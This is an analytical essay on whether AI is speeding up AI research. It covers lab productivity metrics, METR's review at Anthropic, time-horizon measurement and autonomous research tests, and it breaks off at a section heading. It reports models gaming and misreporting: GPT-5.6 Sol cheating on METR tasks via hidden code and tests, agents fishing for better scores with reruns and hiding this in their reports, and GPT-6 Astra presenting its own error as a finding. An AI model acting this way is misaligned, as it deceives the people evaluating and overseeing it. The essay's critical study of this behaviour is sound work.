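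Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Companies first spend time and money on training, new procedures and reorganisation, which statisticians don't count as output, so measured productivity can stagnate or fall before it rises. Itaú, a bank, gave its programmers agents but kept its old approval process, like a factory that replaced its steam engine without reorganising its work.

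The J-curve is a plausible explanation of weak figures, but someone who believes in a useless technology can also always say that the gains are coming. We can test the theory by checking whether companies that have already reorganised pull ahead of similar companies that have not.

Models may also not be good enough yet to do whole jobs. The research group Epoch AI tested this on its own work by giving six leading models 11 realistic tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

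The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this still counts as failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. The models were best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse at work that needed judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

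The test measures whether AI can replace a person, so it probably understates how much AI can help one. A draft that meets 65% of the requirements may save hours if the faults are easy to find. Astra's mistake was harder to spot, and a busy reader could have accepted the finding without noticing the error. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are also too few to show much about other workplaces.

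Hong and colleagues use the result to suggest why the economic effects lag behind the capabilities. Companies save only part of the labour while someone still has to check and repair everything, but they can hand a task over completely once a model reliably meets the standard. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If models become this reliable at many tasks at around the same time, the economic gains could arrive quite suddenly after years of disappointing figures.

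### Why national figures reveal little about AI research

AI research is too small a part of the economy for its speed to show up in national statistics. Suppose AI research accounts for 0.3% of a country's output, and AI doubles the number of discoveries researchers in the field make in a year. Even if statisticians counted every discovery at full value, the result would be a one-time rise of 0.3% in national output.

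Most of a speedup in a company's own research would not show up in national accounts at first, because they generally value that research at what it costs. If Anthropic made twice as many discoveries with the same staff and chips, its measured research output would stay the same. The gain would appear only later, when customers bought better models or used them to produce more.

Strong national economic figures would be equally hard to interpret. Building data centres adds to output in the year of construction, whether or not the chips inside them speed up research. Hospitals and insurers could become more productive by automating paperwork with existing models, even if AI research did not speed up.

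Weak productivity figures could still slow the loop by discouraging the investors who help to pay for chips. If the gains stay small for long enough, AI companies may have to slow down for lack of funds, even if AI is making their researchers much faster.

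## How much AI has sped up research inside the AI companies

AI has probably made research at the leading AI companies much faster, so the third premise holds at least in part. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal records and estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals. It guessed that AI caused most of the increase. The companies' own figures sound more dramatic, but many measure activity, such as code merged or hours agents spent running, rather than improvement in the models.

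### Code and staff estimates at Anthropic

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic reports that the number stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer. The company calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because counting lines ignores their quality. It also says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, so they have little reason to pad the count.

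An eightfold increase in code may imply a large gain in research output, though less than eightfold. In a METR note, Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that new lines of code are as good and as concise as the old ones. Others at METR disagree. A simple model of the argument treats research output as the square root of code times everything else, the same rule as in METR's example of the engineer who writes documents and code changes. If code increases eightfold and everything else stays the same, output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

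The eightfold rise in merged code is too large for a model in which every project needs a fixed mix of coding and other work. By Amdahl's law, if coding used to take half of researchers' time, cutting that time to zero would only double the projects they finish and the code they merge. To merge eight times as much, they must be using far more code per project, and the extra code may not be worth much. One commenter replying to Kwa on LessWrong reports testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. If eight new lines were worth as much as three old ones, the square-root model would give a gain of 1.7 times instead of 2.8.

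Staff have also estimated their own gains, and their estimates have risen with each generation of models. The earliest figure below comes from the system card (a safety document published with the model) for Claude Opus 4.5, which wunan discussed on LessWrong. The second comes from Anthropic's essay, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports the third.

| Date | Who answered | Model | Estimated gain |
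|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Heavy users | Claude Opus 4.5 | Median 2 times, mean above 3 |
| March 2026 | 130 staff on research teams | Claude Mythos Preview | Median about 4 times |
| October 2026 | Staff voting by emoji in Slack | Best internal model | Average about 12 times |

The rows come from three different groups answering three different questions, so they do not form a trend line. The March poll had the most carefully worded question. Staff compared their output with what they would have produced without any AI, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude jobs people take on only because AI has made them less work. Even so, Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than 4, and METR's 2025 trial showed that developers can feel faster while working more slowly. METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence.

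### Greenblatt's objection to the fourfold gain

Anthropic published the fourfold estimate in its system card for Mythos Preview. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that it was unclear what the number meant, and that one natural reading would be alarming if true. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt separates several things that "four times more productive" could mean:

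- AI is as useful to Anthropic as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. This is the labour speed-up.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many similar employees. Greenblatt considers this worth much less than the same number of people working faster.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. As METR's "Cadillac tasks" show, this can be true even if the company gained much less.

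Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the labour speed-up was only about 1.55 times. If the true figure had been 4, Greenblatt's median forecast for the arrival of an "automated coder" would have dropped from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

To show what each figure implies for the pace of AI progress, Greenblatt uses a simple formula:

software progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is the labour speed-up and C is the growth in experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. If L is 4 and C does not change, software improves about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to better software and one third to bigger training runs, so AI progress overall would be about 1.75 times as fast. With a labour speed-up of 1.55, it would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

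The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers labour exponents between 0.3 and 0.7 at least somewhat plausible, and over that range a fourfold labour speed-up makes overall progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast. The formula is still useful because it shows that anyone who takes the fourfold figure literally should also believe that AI progress had already sped up a great deal by the spring of 2026.

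Anthropic estimated in its system card that doubling the pace of progress would require roughly ten times the uplift it was then seeing. If the current uplift was 4x, as in the survey, that would mean an uplift of about 40x. Greenblatt's formula requires a labour speed-up of only about 5.3x. Greenblatt suspected that the survey mostly captured "vibes" and asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people had spent answering it.

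METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey. In February 2026, Anthropic used its staff's answers to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence for this. Its objections included the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

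The two surveys show that staff opinion can mislead in either direction. Counting a missing answer as a "no" makes AI look less capable, while counting work that nobody would otherwise have done makes it look more useful. METR's review also raised the point that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it, which became more important later in the year.

### What OpenAI measured

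OpenAI published two reports on its own research in the autumn of 2026. The first, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. An agent workday is eight hours of one agent running. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. By October the average had reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

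Running time measures how much researchers use agents, but not how useful the agents' work is. Eight hours spent pursuing a bad idea add as much to the total as eight hours spent fixing a serious bug. The 3.1 figure therefore does not mean that OpenAI has gained three extra researchers for each one it employs.

The same is true of spending. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. By October the median was $2,400 a day, or roughly half a million dollars over a working year. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest users' daily usage at up to $23,000. OpenAI pays less than its customers to run its own models, so these figures overstate its costs, but they show that agents had become a major input to research and that their use was growing very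 quickly.

A survey of 101 people, also described by The Rundown AI, gives a more informative number. The median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If that is the most they would give up, then 60 people with agents are worth about as much as 100 without them, a gain of 1.7 times. This is equivalent to having 1.7 times as many employees, rather than employees who work 1.7 times as fast, so the labour speed-up would be lower still. The trade was hypothetical, but the gain it implies is far below the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in the same season.

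OpenAI measures agents' usefulness most directly by how often they finish the tasks researchers give them. The November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, has the latest estimates. Agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Needing no help is a demanding standard, since an agent that needs a single correction may still save most of a day. OpenAI noted in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the first half of the year involved at least one human intervention. An AI system did the grading for the September report, which left out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

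### How the choice of tasks changes the success rate

Agents' success rates depend heavily on the type of work. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of those that involved writing code for inference (running finished models for users). Monitoring a training run means looking for known warning signs, while inference code has to work quickly and correctly inside a large existing system.

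Researchers can therefore raise the overall success rate by delegating different work, even if the model doesn't improve. Suppose a model always succeeds on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. If a fifth of the delegated tasks are monitoring and the rest are serving, the overall rate is 36%. If researchers learn what the model is good at and monitoring grows to three fifths, the rate rises to 57%. OpenAI's task mix did change between March and October, and The Rundown AI points out that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement.

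The bias can also go the other way. As researchers come to trust agents, they may give them harder problems that take a person the same number of hours, so the success rate could barely change even if the model is much better. OpenAI saw researchers delegate more long and high-level tasks during 2026. We therefore cannot tell from the doubling alone whether it overstates or understates how much the agents improved. Testing each new model on the same tasks would avoid this problem, but those tasks might soon stop resembling researchers' work.

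These rates leave out tasks that nobody delegates, which matters for the third premise because choosing what to research is part of the job. In OpenAI's breakdown of agent use by type of work, high-level planning was still a minimal share of agents' output in August. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped to generate key insights about training the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

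Anthropic has tried to cover the whole research process with one index. The Rundown AI reports that the share of work Claude "led" on this index rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and the index weights each task by how long people would take to do it. Claude supplied some of the ratings. Anthropic's 26% is a share of all the work in the index, so it measures something different from OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on work that people chose to delegate.

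More activity should eventually produce more results, and OpenAI found some signs of this. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. Researchers also asked fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and one support team stopped holding office hours because agents could solve many of the problems people used to bring. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. OpenAI expected a smaller speedup in overall progress than in these measures.

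### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster and, if so, how much of that was due to AI, which is a more useful question than how much researchers were using AI. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a small team examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training, staffing and computing power. They also interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

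*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models. METR also kept control of its methods and conclusions, which makes its assessment much more credible than a company's account of itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but the team said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The estimate covers "well-specified" tasks, which have a clear goal and which a computer or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have sped up less.

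#### From benchmark scores to a rate

The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI designed to summarise a model's results on many benchmarks in one score. Anthropic calls its internal version AECI. Simply averaging the percentages would work badly, because strong models all get close to 100% on old benchmarks and weak ones get close to zero on new ones. The ECI method instead estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time:

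expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Old and new models usually share some benchmarks with the models in between, so the method can place them all on one scale even if the oldest and newest were never tested on the same benchmark.

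METR plotted Anthropic's scores over time, dating unreleased models by when most employees got access to them. In its main analysis, the trend was 1.9 times as steep after October 2025 as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) estimates from METR's graph that the recent trend is about 29 points a year, which would put the earlier one at about 15.

That comparison only makes sense if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 100, 115 and 144. The second year's gain is 1.9 times the first. A different assumption about how difficulty varies among the tasks could compress the top of the scale and give the newest model 132 instead, even though it answered the same questions correctly. The ratio would then be only 1.1. METR found that its estimate could fall anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on such assumptions,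 most of which fitted the data about equally well.

| Analysis | Later pace as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| dprkay: jump at Mythos, then a steeper slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay: the same, with the change ten weeks later | 1.69 |
| Overall judgment of most of the METR team | About 2 |

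The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of models or scale, so the real uncertainty is wider. All of these estimates are above 1, which is fairly good evidence of some acceleration, but the public benchmark data alone are not enough to establish that the pace doubled. METR's judgment also relied on evidence that Anthropic would not let it publish.

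Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He argues that these scores also rule out a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived followed by a return to the old pace, an explanation that would fit the data from public models alone. dprkay still thinks there was a jump but that the slope changed too, with progress at perhaps 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and about 2 times by the end of METR's review.

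#### Whether Anthropic was catching up

Anthropic's models improved relatively slowly for a time before late 2025, so part of the apparent acceleration may be a recovery. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a reason in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). Across the industry, the best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's models drove that change, and nostalgebraist finds no similar speed-up in Anthropic's models until late 2025. Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

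This is a serious alternative. Epoch AI has found that reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models, on top of a one-off jump in performance. Coding agents were far less capable in 2024, so a new training method can evidently double the pace of progress without much help from them. The alternative might also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models, since OpenAI's earlier gains would make the older trend steeper.

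This explanation could still be right even though Anthropic's faster pace has lasted a year, since OpenAI's pace also stayed high after its own change in 2024. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know which improvements went into each Anthropic model and how researchers found them, and Anthropic keeps that sort of information secret.

#### Why METR credits AI with most of the increase

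METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, did not account for the change.

Several other causes remained, including new training methods and hiring. METR thought that factors other than AI had played a large role in late 2025 but a much smaller one a year later. One researcher it interviewed said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they tried far more of them. Faster coding could plausibly speed up research in this way, by letting researchers test more ideas as well as test each one faster.

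Among other staff, one named hiring as probably the biggest cause, and another favored a non-AI cause that Anthropic redacted from the report. The staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI. The 80% is best understood as the judgment of informed outsiders who had seen confidential evidence, not as a calculated figure.

The number is also easy to misread because it is a share of the *increase* in pace. If Anthropic's models used to gain 15 points a year and now gain 29, AI would account for about 11 of the extra 14. Without its help they would gain about 18, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.6. If the true acceleration were only 1.4 times and AI caused 80% of it, that factor would be about 1.3.

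This is still a large effect. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Researchers' work must have sped up more than the models' overall progress, because labour is only one input to that progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers a much larger labour speed-up from METR's doubling. But the staff's figure of 12 still looks too high for labour speed-up. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold labour speed-up would make overall progress about three times as fast, which is at the top of the range METR considered plausible.

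In October 2026, the faster pace of research still came mainly from AI helping people, not from AI doing the research alone. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on missing evidence, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

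Readers can examine the benchmark trend but little of the case that AI caused it. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the continued acceleration mostly to AI. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how well the evidence supports METR's finding that nothing obvious would soon stop the acceleration. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

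The redactions are a weakness, but the evidence is more credible than the withdrawn MIT materials paper because METR, an independent group, saw Anthropic's records, questioned the people who produced them and described its own doubts in detail. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions, including that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to determine.

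Anthropic's explanation for the secrecy is believable, because competitors would value a list of the methods that most improved its models. But this also gives companies the most reason to hide the strongest evidence for the third premise. If a second outside group had the same access, we could at least see whether it reached the same judgment as METR.

### The August report and the threshold

METR also compared its findings with what Anthropic had told the public three months earlier. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true speedup could plausibly be more than twofold.

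METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two", which was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but could equally have been read as 1.3. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

METR and Anthropic disagreed more about the pace of research than about the immediate danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Measures of pace had also become more important because other tests were becoming less informative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's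 commentary on Anthropic's report, observes that the company kept its rating for automated research at "low" with less conviction than before, since its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, its models' overall capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the speedup is plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

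In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argued on November 6 that the company had already crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

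The statement is therefore partly a forecast, and it does not independently confirm METR's estimate. The doubling METR estimated also might not meet the policy's definition. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with a period that included a slow stretch, while the policy uses the fastest sustained earlier rate. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities.

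The announcement also casts doubt on Anthropic's earlier reasoning. In the spring, the company estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require roughly ten times the uplift it was then seeing. By October, staff estimates of uplift had only tripled, from 4 to 12, yet METR already put the pace at about twice the old rate. Either Anthropic had badly underestimated how much progress would speed up when staff worked faster, or its polls were not measuring the kind of uplift its calculation needed.

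## Whether AI agents can do AI research on their own

AI agents can do nearly all the engineering in an AI research project, but in tests in 2026 they did not carry out a whole project as well as a good human researcher. The strong form of the third premise, which requires AI to replace researchers rather than help them, therefore does not yet hold. If people still have to pick the questions and judge the answers, the agents can produce only as much research as those people have time for.

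### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task, and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. Where it has no reliable times, METR mostly relies on an expert's estimate.

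Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 2.4 hours, so its 80% horizon is about a fifth of h.

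The horizon measures how hard a task an agent can do, not how long it can work. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

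METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. METR times people who are new to each task, so someone who knew the project would be faster. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the doubling time for AI time horizons at a little over six months from 2019 to 2025. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) puts it at four months, which would multiply the horizon by eight each year.

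The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow. Counting the testers' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

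A steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean that models are improving steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes falls mostly within the easier range, so the early part of the trend probably exaggerates how much the models improved.

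### Why the measurements are getting worse

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and getting harder to measure. METR's work earlier that year shows several reasons for this.

The simplest problem is that METR was running out of hard tasks. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had reached a horizon of 16 hours, above which METR considers estimates unreliable on the task suite it had used until then. Few of the tasks are very long, and not all of the long ones have been timed with people doing them. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small statistical choices also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

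Cheating caused a bigger problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in the summer. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the model's result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

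| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

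Much of research has no automatic test, so longer tasks solve only part of the problem. METR's November update therefore added more open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tests like these are closer to research, but they are slow and depend on the graders' opinions. A standard METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, too many for experts to read one by one.

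In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the existing horizons are already badly misleading. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, Naam gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. Naam's estimates from the companies' own data are about 12 minutes for OpenAI, which is 133 times shorter, and about 9 minutes for Google, which is 177 times shorter.

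The gap is real, but these figures probably exaggerate it. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation. The 80% standard is also very hard to meet on real work. If one in five of the jobs that staff delegate is impossible or too vague to complete, even a perfect agent can only just reach 80%. The gap looks much smaller at 50%. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours in October, which suggests a horizon of two or three hours, compared with METR's 11.3 hours for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that difference arises because OpenAI's staff are familiar with the projects they work on and METR's testers are not.

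### Reinventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a more direct test of research ability by Epoch AI. Epoch asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Post-training improves a model after it has learned to predict text. Each agent received 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

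Neither agent came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains from breaking the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that remaining improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

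Both agents made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so anyone who tries often enough and reports the best score will appear to have made progress. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will, on average, be about 1.5 points above the method's true score. The agents' reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left its reruns out. Both reports also presented the methods as more original than they were.

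Newer models were probably trained on the SDPO paper, so they had less to invent, but they also fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but stopped after several bad results. Even when Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper, the model could not match the published gain.

Epoch tested agents against only one paper, which cannot show how often they would succeed. An agent that could match one human paper in five would still fail on a randomly chosen one 80% of the time. Epoch also chose a paper whose method had worked, while researchers try many ideas that fail and never publish them. A typical researcher with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched SDPO either, so the test is weak evidence about how agents compare with an average researcher. It is better evidence that the agents' reports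 needed checking, and that knowing a good idea was not enough for them to make it work.

Epoch also can't reuse the target for long, because the test stops measuring invention once new models have learned about SDPO. Epoch then has to find another method that those models haven't seen.

### Two unpublished questions

Another way to keep the answer out of the training data is to use unpublished research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model for tables was built to handle. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension,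 $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had to fix one bug in the agent software and ask for clearer writing, but did not help with the research. The agents did not get stuck in errors they could not resolve, although most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to.

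Both papers were still clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the other scored 1. The agents' first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but they dropped the ambitious ones after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents then spent days refining weak results and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

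The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. Bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, because both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have led to rejection, and the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. In a repeat of one question, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the log of each run shows in detail where the work went wrong.

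AI-written papers have done better in ordinary peer review. In 2025, workshop reviewers scored one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues give good reasons not to rely on such successes. Developers can submit many papers and report only the ones that get in. Also, when the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, it found that repeating the review process would lead to about half of the accepted papers being rejected.

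### Executing, judging and choosing

Agents are best at building and running experiments that someone has already specified. They can beat experts when the goal is to improve a measurable score. Kirgis and colleagues report that agents have outperformed people at speeding up the training of a small language model and at using weak models to train stronger ones. As in mathematics, a computer can score such work, so companies can train models directly on it.

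Judging research means deciding whether the evidence supports a conclusion and whether to continue the work. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, one agent tested a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The grader called this "a huge leap". The agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but buried them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again.

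The evidence on whether agents can choose what to research is more mixed. METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed. In Fujimura (2026), *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, a coding agent picked its own questions and completed a paper in all five runs on a laptop. AI reviewers placed the papers at or near workshop level. But in earlier runs, the agent's choice of questions changed a lot when Fujimura reworded the one or two sentences describing the research area, so a person still influenced the choice. AI reviews are also weak evidence of quality, since one of the review tools in the study by Kirgis and colleagues recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the experts later rejected.

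On the other side, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* cites research in which AI predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Choosing between two ideas is easier than thinking of a good one, but the agents in the Kirgis study also started with sensible hypotheses. Their worst decisions came later, when a first test failed and they had to decide whether the idea or the test was at fault. Fable 5.1 may have misjudged a failed test in the same way when it abandoned SDPO, a method known to work.

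Agents that can do "all the engineering" still failed to reproduce a known method because getting a method to work for the first time involves many small judgments about which bad results to ignore.

### The cost of checking

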